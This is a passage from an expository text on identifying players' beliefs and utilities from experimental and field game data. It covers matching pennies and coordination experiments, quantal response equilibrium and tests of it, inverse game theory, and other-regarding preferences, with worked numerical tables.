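To find the two constants, the researcher needs two more pieces of information. These could come from the subjects' own reports of their beliefs, or from assuming that beliefs are correct in two of the treatments. That assumption is weaker than QRE's, which is that beliefs are correct in all treatments. With this weaker assumption, the answer in the example depends heavily on which two treatments the researcher picks.

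| Treatments with correct beliefs | α | β | Her belief in the remaining treatment | His actual frequency there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.67 | 3.33 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

All three rows fit her choices perfectly, but β is three times as large in the last row as in the first. Assuming that she prefers more money to less sometimes rules out a row, because her payments then determine the sign of α. Here α is negative in every row, so its sign does not distinguish them.

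One correct belief is enough if the player's payoff matrix is symmetric with a constant diagonal. This means that she gets one amount when the two actions match and another when they differ, as in matching pennies. Her gain from playing 1 when he plays 0 is then exactly her loss from playing 1 when he plays 1. This makes β equal to −2α, and the line becomes

S = α · (1 − 2B)

If we know B in one treatment, we can calculate α and use it to calculate the beliefs in all the others. The known belief must not be 0.5, because S is then zero whatever α is.

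### Matching pennies

Aguirregabiria and Xie applied the method to a matching pennies experiment that Goeree and Holt published in 2001. Fifty economics undergraduates at the University of Virginia took part, half in each role, and each played all three versions of the game once. The payments below are in cents, with the row player's first. The amount *x* was 80, 320 or 44, depending on the version.

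| | Column plays 0 | Column plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 0** | x, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Row plays 1** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Only the row player's money changes, so the choices that reveal beliefs are the column player's. She earns more when the two actions differ.

| x | Share of row players choosing 1 | Share of column players choosing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 320 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
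| 44 | 0.92 | 0.20 |

Column players changed their behaviour a great deal, and in the right direction, although their own payments stayed the same. When *x* was 320, nearly all row players chose 0 and most column players chose 1. Under the logit formula, the column players' log-odds are 0.08, 1.66 and −1.39, which gives a ratio of −0.93, compared with −0.83 from the row players' actual frequencies. None of Aguirregabiria and Xie's tests rejected the hypothesis that beliefs were correct, and every p-value was above 0.5.

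If the column players' belief was correct when *x* was 320, α is about 1.80. This implies they believed the row player would choose 1 with probability 0.88 when *x* was 44 and 0.48 when *x* was 80. The actual frequencies were 0.92 and 0.52. The version with *x* at 80 would be a poor benchmark because row players split almost evenly there, so the formula divides one number close to zero by another and gives a meaningless α of −2.

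The agreement is good, but there were only 25 subjects in each role, and the test has the limitation described above. The column players' choices fit just as well if α is doubled to 3.60 and the distance of every belief from 0.5 is halved, which gives beliefs of 0.27 when *x* was 320 and 0.69 when it was 44. The data are therefore consistent with column players who predicted accurately, but also with column players who underestimated the effect of *x* and cared more about the 40 cents at stake.

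The experiment reveals much less about the row players, because the column player's payments never changed. Goeree and Holt thought row players chose based on their own payments without considering how the column player would respond. Aguirregabiria and Xie could not confirm this. The 96 per cent who chose 0 when *x* was 320 may have valued 320 cents very highly, or they may have expected the column player to choose 0 often enough to make their own choice worthwhile.

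### A coordination game

The second application uses an experiment by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, in which students in Frankfurt played in groups of 4, 7 or 10. Each student chose between a safe action, which paid a fixed amount between 1.5 and 13.5 euros, and a risky one, which paid 15 euros if enough of the others also chose it and nothing otherwise. The required share of the others was one third, two thirds or all.

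Aguirregabiria and Xie use the required share and the group size, because no payment here changes for one player alone. Both affect how likely a player thinks success is, without changing what she earns from success, failure or the safe action. The results below are for groups of seven with a safe payment of 4.5 euros.

| Share of the others needed | Share choosing the risky action | Estimated belief in success | Actual probability of success |
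|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Two thirds | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| One third | 0.86 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The actual probability follows from the choice frequencies. If each of the six others takes the risk with probability 0.5, the probability that all of them do is 0.5⁶, or about 0.02. Subjects were too pessimistic when success required only two thirds or one third of the others to take the risk, although the evidence is clear only for two thirds (p = 0.001, compared with 0.051 for one third). They tended to be too optimistic when success required all of the others. At a safe payment of 1.5 euros, they put the probability that all six others would take the risk at 0.35, while the actual probability was 0.13.

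The test rejected the hypothesis of correct beliefs most consistently at a safe payment of 3 euros. It did not reject the hypothesis at 12 and 13.5 euros, but few subjects took the risk at those amounts, so there was less variation to test.

The estimated utility of money was convex for small amounts and concave for larger ones, so subjects seemed to seek risk when little was at stake and avoid it when more was. If a researcher assumed that utility equals money, errors in the utility function would show up as errors in beliefs. A weakness of these estimates is that they assume correct beliefs in a few treatments, which Aguirregabiria and Xie chose mainly by how well they passed the test. At 13.5 euros, this assumption produced a utility function that fell as money rose. They concluded that beliefs there were probably wrong, although the test had not rejected the hypothesis that they were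 correct.

These figures come from the 2016 working paper. The published version, *Identification of Non-Equilibrium Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2021), keeps the same condition for testing beliefs and also gives conditions for identifying each individual's utilities and beliefs without restricting how people differ.

### When the player cares about the other player's money

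The exclusion restriction fails if the row player cares what the column player earns, because changing his money then changes her utility too. Suppose her utility is

u = own payment + θ × other's payment

where a positive θ means that she likes him to earn more and a negative θ that she resents it. If c(i,j) is his payment when she plays *i* and he plays *j*, then

α = her own monetary gain + θ · [c(1,0) − c(0,0)]

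and her gain when he plays 1 contains a similar term, θ · [c(1,1) − c(0,1)]. A researcher who changes his payments may therefore change α and β as well as B.

For example, suppose that playing 1 instead of 0 changes her own payment by −1 if he plays 0 and by 3 if he plays 1, and that her action does not initially affect his payment. Her belief is 0.5, so S is 1. The researcher then gives him 4 more when both play 1. Suppose her belief stays at 0.5, and the researcher knows the original values α = −1 and β = 4 and uses them to work out her belief.

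| θ | Her gain if he plays 0 | Her gain if he plays 1 | S | Belief the researcher infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 5 | 2 | 0.75 |

The researcher would report a large change in belief in the first and last rows, although only the player's feelings about the outcome had changed. In reality, her belief would probably change too, because the other player now has more reason to play 1, and the reported change would combine both effects.

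The matching pennies data limit how strong this concern could have been. When *x* was 320 and the row player chose 0, a column player who chose 1 instead of 0 gained 40 cents and cost him 280. With θ between 1/7 and 1, choosing 1 could not have been better for her whatever she expected him to do, yet 84 per cent of column players chose it. A smaller θ could still distort the results. At θ = 0.05, her gain from choosing 1 when the row player chose 0 would be worth 38 cents when *x* was 80 but only 26 when it was 320, and the method treats these gains as equal.

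The coordination game has the same problem, though less obviously. If success requires everyone to take the risk, a single safe choice costs each person who took it 15 euros, whereas one safe choice rarely matters if success requires only a third of the others. A subject who cares about the group therefore has more reason to take the risk when the requirement is high, apart from any difference in what she expects the others to do.

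When concern for the other player has this linear form, the researcher can avoid the problem by paying the column player a bonus of 4 whenever he plays 1, whatever she does, instead of raising his payment in one cell. The bonus gives him a reason to play 1 and adds 4θ to her utility in both cells of that column. The added 4θ is an opponent-only payoff term, so it doesn't affect her choice at a given belief, and S stays at 1 for every θ in the table. The remedy is less reliable if she compares their payments, because the bonus may put him ahead of her after one of her actions but not the other. Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, mentions that he and Xie have since proposed an experimental design that allows for other-regarding preferences.

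### Field data

Outside the laboratory, a researcher cannot set anyone's payoffs and has to find a variable that affects one firm's costs or revenue without directly affecting its rivals' profits. Aguirregabiria's examples include the prices a firm pays for its inputs, its productivity, its capital stock and whether it is already in the market. A firm that was open last year does not pay the entry cost again, so it is more likely to be open this year. Whether it was open last year affects a rival's current profit only through whether it is open now.

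In a simple entry game where action 1 is entering the market, the α in S = α + βB is a firm's profit when its rival stays out, less the cost of entry, and β is the effect of competition, which is normally negative.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, extend the test of correct beliefs to games in which firms make decisions over many periods. If the researcher also has reliable estimates of beliefs at two values of the excluded variable, the firms' beliefs and payoffs are identified. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), they applied the method to the number of restaurants that McDonald's and Burger King opened in the United Kingdom, and found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. Assuming correct beliefs led to substantially underestimating the effect of competition.

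This can happen, for example, when the firm underreacts to a change in its rival's behaviour. β is the change in S divided by the change in the firm's belief, so a researcher who uses the change in the rival's actual behaviour instead will divide by too large a number. If the rival's probability of entry rises by 0.3 and the firm's belief rises by only 0.1, the estimated effect of competition is a third of the true one.

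Aguirregabiria argues that biased beliefs are more likely in new markets and after changes in regulation. He also warns that the exclusion restrictions economists usually rely on to infer the form of competition cannot identify beliefs, which depend on everything that affects demand and costs.

Even when beliefs are correct, field data may not vary enough to reveal payoffs. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, calculate how many different patterns of rival behaviour a researcher needs. If the market can be in M states and it takes K numbers to describe how a firm's profit depends on its rivals' actions, the minimum is (MK − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up. With two states and one rival who is either in or out, the researcher needs at least three patterns. If profits are otherwise unrestricted, the researcher also needs two different laws for how the market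 changes over time, because a change in future value can offset a change in current profit.

Three patterns are enough in principle, even if the rival enters with probabilities 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, but estimates from such data would be too imprecise to be of much use. Liu and Lin show that when a rival's behaviour varies a tenth as much, equally precise estimates require about a hundred times as much data. If the payoff depends jointly on what two rivals do, they require about ten thousand times as much.

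American Airlines and Southwest illustrate this. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the 2,204 route-quarters examined. Even for the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence on American's payoff, the range of uncertainty was 52.7 logit units wide, while observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Shrinking the first range to the size of the second would take about 35 times as much information.

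### Learning utilities through payments

A researcher who can pay the players can use payments to vary their behaviour instead of waiting for it to vary. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a principal who watches players repeat an unknown game and can add payments that depend on each player's own action. The players only have to be "no-regret" learners, meaning that in the long run each player's average reward is at least as good as it would have been from always playing the best single action. They need not be in equilibrium or hold explicit beliefs.

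Zhang and colleagues explain why a principal can't measure a learning player's difference in utility between two actions by raising the payment for the unpopular one until she switches to it. She responds to her whole history, so payments from earlier rounds still affect her choices after the principal has changed them, and the payment at which she switches need not equal the difference in utility.

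Their solution treats learning as a contest in which the player tries to maximise her utility plus payment and the principal tries to minimise it. If one action were better than the others once payments are included, she would move towards it and the principal would cut its payment. The contest is in equilibrium only when all actions are equally good for her with payments included, so an action worth 0.3 less to her than another ends up with a payment 0.3 higher. The differences in average payments therefore reveal the differences in her utility.

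*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) makes the simpler search work by dividing the rounds into contexts. The paper assumes that a player keeps a separate memory for each context, so she starts afresh in each new one. A mediator then learns one player's utilities as follows.

1. The mediator picks a combination of actions for the other players and pays each of them 2 for playing their part. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, so this makes the chosen action better than any other by at least 1, and the others rarely deviate.
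2. The mediator picks one of the target player's actions and looks for the gap between its utility and that of her best action. At first the gap could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the mediator tries payments of 0.25 and 0.75 for the action, each for many rounds in its own context.
3. If the chosen combination of actions appears in at least three quarters of the rounds, the payment was roughly enough to cover the gap, or more. If it appears in at most a quarter, the payment was roughly equal to the gap or fell short of it. At least one of the two payments always gives a clear result.
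4. The mediator narrows the range by at least a tenth and repeats the test with two new payments until the range is as small as required.

Repeating this for every player, every action and every combination of the others' actions gives the whole game. The estimates are within ε of the true utilities, apart from a term that depends only on the other players' actions. The number of rounds is at most of the order of

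M · n³ · C² / ε²

where *n* is the number of players, M is the number of combinations of actions and C measures how slowly the players learn. Zhang and colleagues' bound for several players grew with the fifth power of M. If the players choose at random, as most learning algorithms do, the guarantee holds with high probability.

In the earlier equation, the mediator holds B close to 0 and then close to 1 to measure α and α + β separately. The payments also fix the scale of utility, because the method assumes that each unit paid adds one unit to the recipient's utility. Each payment depends only on the recipient's own action, so if the players care about each other in the linear way described above, it enters the others' utilities as an opponent-only term. In that case, the estimated utilities include any concern the players have for one another.

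The mediator must be able to offer payments twice as large as the whole range of utilities, and to keep offering them for many rounds. With two players and C equal to 1, the formula for test length gives 9,216 rounds at each of the first two payments, and more as the range narrows. Software can play that many rounds and keep a separate memory for each context, but a person could do neither and would probably remember the earlier payments when the context changed.

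## Assuming correct beliefs: quantal response equilibrium and inverse game theory

QRE assumes that every player's belief is correct. An observer who accepts this can replace one player's belief with the other player's actual choice frequencies, which leaves only the first player's payoffs unknown.

Let p(j) be the observed frequency of the other player's action *j*, and set the precision to 1 to fix the scale of utility. Her log-odds between actions *i* and *k* are then

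log [P(i) / P(k)] = Σ p(j) · [u(i,j) − u(k,j)]

The weights p(j) are now known, so the equation is linear in her utilities. But a single game still gives too few equations. A two-by-two game gives one equation for two utility differences, and a three-by-three game gives two equations for six.

In the earlier single-game example, her log-odds of choosing action 1 were 1. If he plays each action half the time and she knows it, the observer can rule out differences of −2 and 2, which required a belief of 0.75. Differences of −1 and 3 still fit, as do differences of 1 and 1. To tell these apart, the observer needs a second game in which his play changes but her utilities stay the same. If he plays action 1 three quarters of the time in that game, her log-odds are 2 when the differences are −1 and 3, and 1 when both are 1.

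Experimenters often also assume that utility equals money, which leaves only λ to estimate. Many studies have judged QRE by how closely its predictions at the best-fitting λ match the observed choice frequencies.

### What a good fit shows

In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) asked how informative such a fit is. The logit formula is a special case of a model in which a player adds a random error with mean zero to the expected payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The errors may be miscalculations, or tastes that the payoff table leaves out. If they are independent draws from an extreme value distribution, the model produces the logit formula.

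If the researcher can choose the error distributions freely, QRE can match any choice frequencies in any finite normal-form game, as long as every action has positive probability. This holds even if the errors must either be independent across actions or have the same distribution for every action, but requiring both excludes some behaviour.

The construction is short when there are two actions. In Healy's prisoner's dilemma, D is dominant for a player who cares only about her own dollars. Suppose that 90 per cent of players had cooperated. Then C is worth 1 + 9 · 0.9 = 9.1 dollars and D is worth 5 + 10 · 0.9 = 14, so QRE has to explain why 90 per cent of players choose C when it is worth 4.9 dollars less.

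Suppose D has no error, and the error on C is 9.8 with probability 0.9 and −88.2 with probability 0.1, which averages zero, as the model requires. When the error is positive, C seems to be worth 18.9 and the player picks it. Otherwise she picks D. She therefore cooperates with probability 0.9, and since the other player does the same, both have correct beliefs. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, illustrate this method with payoffs of 1 and 2. For any gap H between the two actions' expected payoffs, an error on the worse action of 2H with probability *p*, and −2Hp/(1 − p) otherwise, makes her choose that action with probability *p*.

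The same choices can arise when the errors on C and D have identical distributions, rather than C having errors and D none. Suppose the error on D is uniformly distributed between −49 and 49. The error on C is the error on D plus 9.8, minus 98 if that sum exceeds 49, which wraps it around to the bottom of the range. The error on C is then also uniformly distributed between −49 and 49. But it is 9.8 above the error on D nine times in ten and 88.2 below it otherwise, so the player chooses exactly as before.

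This result matters even more when the payoffs are unknown. If every payoff table is compatible with every pattern of play, play in one game gives no reason to favour one table over another. Haile and colleagues call this a more negative result than a failure of point identification, because the data rule out no payoff table. An analyst who infers utilities from a single game relies entirely on the assumed shape of the errors.

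The logit formula excludes more in some games than in others. In Healy's prisoner's dilemma, it excludes cooperation rates above one half, but for any rate below that, some value of λ fits. With three or more actions, it usually confines the choice frequencies to a curve, which is a strong restriction. Haile and colleagues therefore suggest simulating the range of outcomes a specification could produce before treating a good fit as strong evidence.

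Field data raise the same problem, because QRE has the same mathematical form as an equilibrium among players with private information about their own payoffs. Liu, Vuong and Xu (2018), in *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types*, study two-action games in which private information may be correlated between players. Their most general model can explain almost any choice probabilities. Even if observed market characteristics are unrelated to the private information, the set of payoffs that fit the data is unbounded. Liu, Vuong and Xu identify payoffs, up to location and scale, only by adding exclusion restrictions and requiring enough variation in the excluded variables.

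### Regular QRE

Goeree and colleagues responded to an early version of this result by restricting how choices depend on expected payoffs. In a regular QRE, every action has positive probability, and choice probabilities vary smoothly with expected payoffs. Raising the expected payoff of one action, with the others fixed, makes a player choose it more often. Within a game, she also chooses better actions more often than worse ones. This last condition, monotonicity, rules out 90 per cent cooperation among selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma.

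These conditions can rule out a lot without any formula for the errors. An example is the following version of matching pennies, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row plays Down** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Up is better for the row player if the column player chooses Left more than one sixth of the time. Suppose the row player chose Up less than half the time. Left would then be better for the column player, who would choose it more than half the time. But then Up would be better for the row player, who would choose it more than half the time, contradicting the assumption. The row player must therefore choose Up at least half the time, and the column player must choose Left between one sixth and one half of the time. Only a sixth of all possible combinations of frequencies meet both conditions.

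Regular QRE also predicts that the row player will choose Up more often if the 9 increases. In a Nash equilibrium, where each player best responds exactly to the other's actual play, the row player's frequencies would not change.

Goeree and Holt's matching pennies data, described in the previous section, illustrate the difference between regular and logit QRE. When *x* was 320, action 0 was worth about 11 cents more to row players than action 1, given column players' actual choices. When *x* was 44, action 1 was worth about 5 cents more. In both versions, most players in each role chose the better action, as monotonicity requires. But if utility equals money in cents, fitting the logit formula requires a precision of 0.28 for row players in the first version and 0.51 in the second, and less than 0.05 for column players in both. No single precision comes close to fitting both roles in both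 versions, although the estimates are rough because the experiment was so small.

Monotonicity can fail under error distributions that do not look contrived. In one example from Goeree and colleagues, three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the errors are normal with variance 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the others. The player picks the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way. They also proved that a QRE is regular if relabelling the actions leaves the joint distribution of the errors unchanged.

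When payoffs are unknown, monotonicity reveals only how a player's actions rank by expected payoff. If the player chooses *i* more often than *k*, then Σ p(j) · [u(i,j) − u(k,j)] is positive, but its size is unknown. Goeree, Holt and colleagues later built a solution concept on this ranking condition alone in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*.

### Testing QRE across games

A researcher can also compare behaviour in related games. Haile and colleagues consider this the most promising way to test QRE, but it requires assuming invariance, meaning that the distribution of errors stays the same when payoffs change. Under this assumption, a player with two actions must choose an action more often in games where its expected advantage over the other is larger.

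Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a statistical test for any number of actions. Let U(i) and P(i) be a player's expected payoffs and choice probabilities in one game, and U′(i) and P′(i) those in another. Under QRE and invariance,

Σ [U′(i) − U(i)] · [P′(i) − P(i)] ≥ 0

so on balance she moves towards actions whose expected payoffs have risen. With more games there are further conditions, for cycles that pass through several games and return to the first. If she used in each game the probabilities from the game before it in the cycle, her total expected payoff could not be higher than it is. Mathematicians call this property cyclic monotonicity.

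In their experiment, 96 students at the University of California, Irvine played card-matching games with three actions. Only the row player's payments differed across the four games. Students played in both roles, with a new random opponent each round. Two of the games differed only in the row player's payment when both played 1, which was 10 in one game and 20 in the other.

| Row player's action | Expected payoff at 10 | Expected payoff at 20 | Share choosing it at 10 | Share choosing it at 20 |
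|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 16.2 | 17.8 | 27% | 47% |
| **2** | 16.5 | 19.7 | 35% | 22% |
| **Joker** | 17.3 | 17.3 | 38% | 31% |

Row players moved towards action 1, where their own payment had risen. But column players also chose their action 1 more often, 49 per cent of the time instead of 33. This mainly raised the expected payoff of the row player's action 2, which paid 30 when the column player chose action 1. The expected payoff of action 2 rose about twice as much as that of action 1, yet row players chose it less. The sum in the formula is about −0.09, which violates the condition.

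Melo and colleagues rejected QRE on the pooled data, with a test statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0. All of the statistic came from the row players' conditions. Because pooling assumes that all students have the same error distribution, they also tested each student separately. They used each student's own play in the other role as her belief about her opponent's play, and rejected quantal response for 29 of the 96 students at the 5 per cent level. Allowing for risk aversion made little difference.

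The individual results are weaker evidence for QRE than they may appear, because they show whether a student responded noisily to an assumed belief but do not test whether her opponents were in equilibrium. The abstract of the published version, *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019), accordingly refers to "individual-level quantal response behavior". The test might also have rejected more students with more rounds, since each student played any one game at most 20 times and, on average, 42 per cent of a student's conditions failed in the raw data.

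### When utility and errors are both unknown

Melo and colleagues had to specify the utility of money in advance. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, specify neither the utility function nor the error distribution. They assume that utility depends only on the player's own money and rises with it, that players maximise expected utility with errors, that beliefs are correct, and that the errors satisfy invariance.

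Let F be the unknown function that turns a difference in expected utility into a choice probability P, and let B be the other player's actual frequency. For fixed own payments,

F⁻¹(P) = α + βB

This is the straight line from the previous section, except that the left side is now unknown too. When the researcher changes the other player's payments, B and P both change, and how P varies with B shows the shape of F. Changing the player's own payments changes α and β but must leave F the same. If F differs, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

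The comparison also catches some errors that the ratio test in the previous section misses, such as a player always underestimating the other's frequency by 20 percentage points.

The researcher still has to fix the scale of utility, but does not have to assume that the median error is zero. If a player's payments for the two actions mirror each other, the researcher can tell from her choices whether she favours one action regardless of payoffs.

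In the experiment, 50 participants in each role played matching pennies for 200 rounds, and one payment per player varied between rounds. The test rejected quantal response for 70 per cent of participants, but this fell to 30 per cent when it allowed a flexible utility function and flexible errors. Logit errors were also strongly rejected. Participants made more small errors and more extremely large ones than the logistic distribution predicts, but fewer in between. They also chose the action at the top of the screen too often.

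Under logit errors, the data rejected the assumption that utility equals money, but with the estimated error distribution, a straight-line utility function fitted about as well as a curved one. A researcher who assumes the wrong error distribution may therefore report risk aversion that the players don't have.

Hoelzemann and colleagues also ran simulations to see how often the tests go wrong. They generated 2,000 rounds of play from a QRE with curved utility and tested for QRE at the 5 per cent level. A test that wrongly assumed linear utility rejected QRE at least 94 per cent of the time, while the flexible test rejected it 7 or 8 per cent of the time. But with 200 rounds, the number each participant played, the flexible test rejected QRE for simulated level-1 players just 26 to 49 per cent of the time. Some participants who passed may therefore not have been responding to their opponents'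 actual behaviour.

### Recovering payoffs from equilibrium play

Inverse game theory infers payoffs from observed play by assuming that the play is an equilibrium. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, do this for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player maximises expected payoff plus a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of the choice probabilities. The solution is a logit QRE whose precision the analyst must know.

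Let Q(i,j) be the row player's payoff, so that the column player gets −Q(i,j), and let p(i) and q(j) be their choice frequencies. Comparing every action with action 1 gives

Σ q(j) · [Q(i,j) − Q(1,j)] = (1/λ) · log [p(i) / p(1)], for each other row action *i*

Σ p(i) · [Q(i,j) − Q(i,1)] = −(1/λ) · log [q(j) / q(1)], for each other column action *j*

If the players have *m* and *n* actions, there are *m* + *n* − 2 linear equations. The payoff table has *mn* entries.

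Assuming a game is zero-sum makes more of the payoffs detectable from choices. Normally, a payoff term that depends only on the opponent's action doesn't affect a player's choices. In a zero-sum game, the column player loses whatever the row player gains from the column player's action, so the term affects the column player's choices. Only a constant added to the whole table remains undetectable. There are still too few equations to solve for the payoffs, with two for three unknowns in a two-by-two game and four for eight in a three-by-three game.

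Liao and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns to *d* by assuming that each payoff is a weighted sum of *d* known features of the two actions. The weights are unique if and only if the equations' coefficient matrix has rank *d*, meaning that *d* of the equations are linearly independent. This requires *d* to be at most *m* + *n* − 2.

For example, suppose the row player gets *a* if the two actions match, plus *b* for playing action 1.

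| Row player's payoff | Column plays 0 | Column plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 0** | a | 0 |
| **Row plays 1** | b | a + b |

Let *p* and *q* now be the frequencies with which the row and column players choose action 1. With λ = 1, the two equations are

Row player's log-odds of playing 1 = b + a · (2q − 1)

Column player's log-odds of playing 1 = a · (1 − 2p)

If the analyst observes *p* = 0.625 and *q* = 0.378, the log-odds are 0.51 and −0.50. The second equation gives *a* = 2, and the first then gives *b* = 1.

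The rank condition fails if *p* is exactly 0.5. The coefficient of *a* in the second equation is then zero, and the column player also plays 1 with probability 0.5. The first equation gives *b* = 0, but *a* could be anything, because both players in ordinary matching pennies choose each action half the time whether the stake is 2 dollars or 200. More observations of the same game would not identify *a*.

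It also fails if there are too many weights. Suppose the row player may also receive *c* from the column player whenever the column player picks 1. The second equation becomes a · (1 − 2p) − c, and many combinations of weights produce the same frequencies of 0.625 and 0.378.

| a | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.49 | −0.50 |

Liao and colleagues then estimate the set of all weights that fit, within a limit on their size. For an analyst who needs a single answer, they suggest the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which here are almost exactly those in the second row. These weights reproduce the observed play but imply that neither player cares about matching. If the true weights are those in the first row and *b* rises by 1, the column player's frequency of action 1 will fall from 0.38 to 0.27, but an analyst using the second row would predict no change.

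Their simulations show the same pattern. With two weights, and four actions for one player and six for the other, the estimated payoffs approached the true ones as the sample grew from a thousand to a million. With six weights and six actions for each player, the estimated payoffs did not necessarily approach the true ones, although the play they implied still approached the true play. That game gave ten equations for six weights, so having more equations than weights does not guarantee that enough of them are independent.

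Liao and colleagues extend the method to games with several periods, in which actions also affect the future. The payoffs in one period are identified only if the rank condition holds in that period and every later one. In a six-period simulation with 100,000 samples, the average error in play was only 0.002, but the error in the payoffs was 1.44. With 10,000 samples, the error in the payoffs was 2.46.

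### Telling solution concepts apart

All of these methods assume a solution concept, which is a rule for how players behave given their payoffs. In *Discerning Solution Concepts*, Kashaev and Salcedo (2019) call a solution concept "discernible" if an observer can determine from the data whether it produced them, and they ask when this is possible.

In their example, two firms can enter a market. A firm earns *k* − *e* if it enters alone and −*e* if both enter, where *e* is a cost that differs between firms and markets. Both firms know both costs, but the researcher does not. Entering is dominant if *e* is negative, and staying out is dominant if *e* exceeds *k*. If both costs lie between 0 and *k*, each firm wants to enter only if the other stays out. Under Nash equilibrium one firm enters, assumed in the example to be the one with the lower cost. Ambiguity-averse firms both stay out because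 they fear the worst case.

Suppose the costs are independent standard normal variables, the firms are averse to ambiguity and *k* is 1. Both firms enter in 25 per cent of markets, neither enters in 14 per cent, and each enters alone in about 30 per cent. Nash equilibrium with *k* = 0.315 gives exactly the same percentages, so the two explanations are observationally equivalent.

But they predict different effects of policy. Suppose the government offers the first firm a subsidy of 1 for entering alone. An analyst who assumes Nash equilibrium would predict that the share of markets with no firm falls from 14 to under 4 per cent. If the firms are in fact averse to ambiguity, the share rises to 17 per cent. The subsidy makes the first firm willing to enter alone in more markets, so in more markets each firm stays out for fear that the other might enter.

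Kashaev and Salcedo show that richer data can rule out such cases. For each firm, the researcher needs a variable that shifts only that firm's payoff and can take any value. One candidate is the distance from a market to an airline's existing network. The unobserved costs must also satisfy a technical condition, which holds if they are normally distributed. The researcher can then work out how firms behave at each combination of payoffs, including those where Nash firms and ambiguity-averse firms would act differently.

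If every player's choice is a best response to some belief that is consistent with rational play, these conditions also identify the payoffs. Kashaev and Salcedo relax that assumption to allow for some forms of collusion and ambiguity aversion. Some payoffs are no longer point identified, but the data can still distinguish a large class of solution concepts.

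## Concern for the other player's payoff or beliefs about the other player's choice

The methods in the previous section assume that the player's belief matches the other player's actual behaviour, and most also assume that she cares only about her own payoff. But many people also care about the other player's payoff. If she does, an observer can infer little about her belief from a single cooperative choice, because one kind of concern leads her to cooperate when she expects cooperation, and another kind leads her to cooperate when she expects defection.

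### Altruism and inequity aversion

Altruism in its simplest form is the linear utility from an earlier section, own payment + θ × other's payment, with a positive θ. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different concern, inequity aversion, which is a dislike of unequal payments in either direction. For two players, the formula is

u = own payment − envy × (amount she is behind) − guilt × (amount she is ahead)

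where envy and guilt are two fixed numbers, and at most one of the two amounts is above zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy is at least as large as guilt. They also assume that guilt is below 1, so she would never throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead.

The table applies both formulas to a prisoner's dilemma. The altruist has a θ of 0.5, and the inequity-averse player has envy and guilt parameters of 0.6 each.

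| Outcome | Her money, his money | Altruist's utility | Inequity-averse player's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| **She cooperates, he defects** | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −3 |
| **She defects, he cooperates** | 5, 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

If *p* is her belief that he will cooperate, her expected gain from cooperating rather than defecting is

Altruist: U(C) − U(D) = 1 − 1.5p

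Inequity-averse player: U(C) − U(D) = 5p − 4

The altruist therefore cooperates only if *p* is below 2/3, and the inequity-averse player only if *p* is above 0.8. An observer who sees one of them cooperate, and knows that she best responds, would draw opposite conclusions about her belief depending on which player she is.

The altruist's threshold follows from how cooperation changes both players' payoffs. If he defects, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 4. If he cooperates, it lowers hers by 2 and raises his by only 3, which is not worth it to her at a θ of 0.5. The inequity-averse player instead wants to avoid a gap between their payoffs. She would be 5 ahead if she defected and he cooperated, and 5 behind if she cooperated and he defected.

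The altruist and the inequity-averse player can still be equally likely to cooperate when choices are noisy. With the precision set to 1, the altruist cooperates with probability 0.62 when her belief is 0.33, and the inequity-averse player cooperates with the same probability when her belief is 0.9. If both beliefs rose by 10 percentage points, the altruist's probability of cooperating would fall to 0.59 and the inequity-averse player's would rise to 0.73. A researcher who could move beliefs in a known direction could therefore tell them apart. Telling subjects how earlier participants chose might be a better way to do this than changing the other player's payments, which can break the exclusion restriction.

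Researchers can also infer preferences by assuming that players' beliefs are correct, but the inference may be wrong. If 30 per cent of people cooperate, a researcher who assumes that players know this will classify a cooperator as an altruist. The cooperator may instead be inequity-averse and greatly overestimate how many others cooperate.

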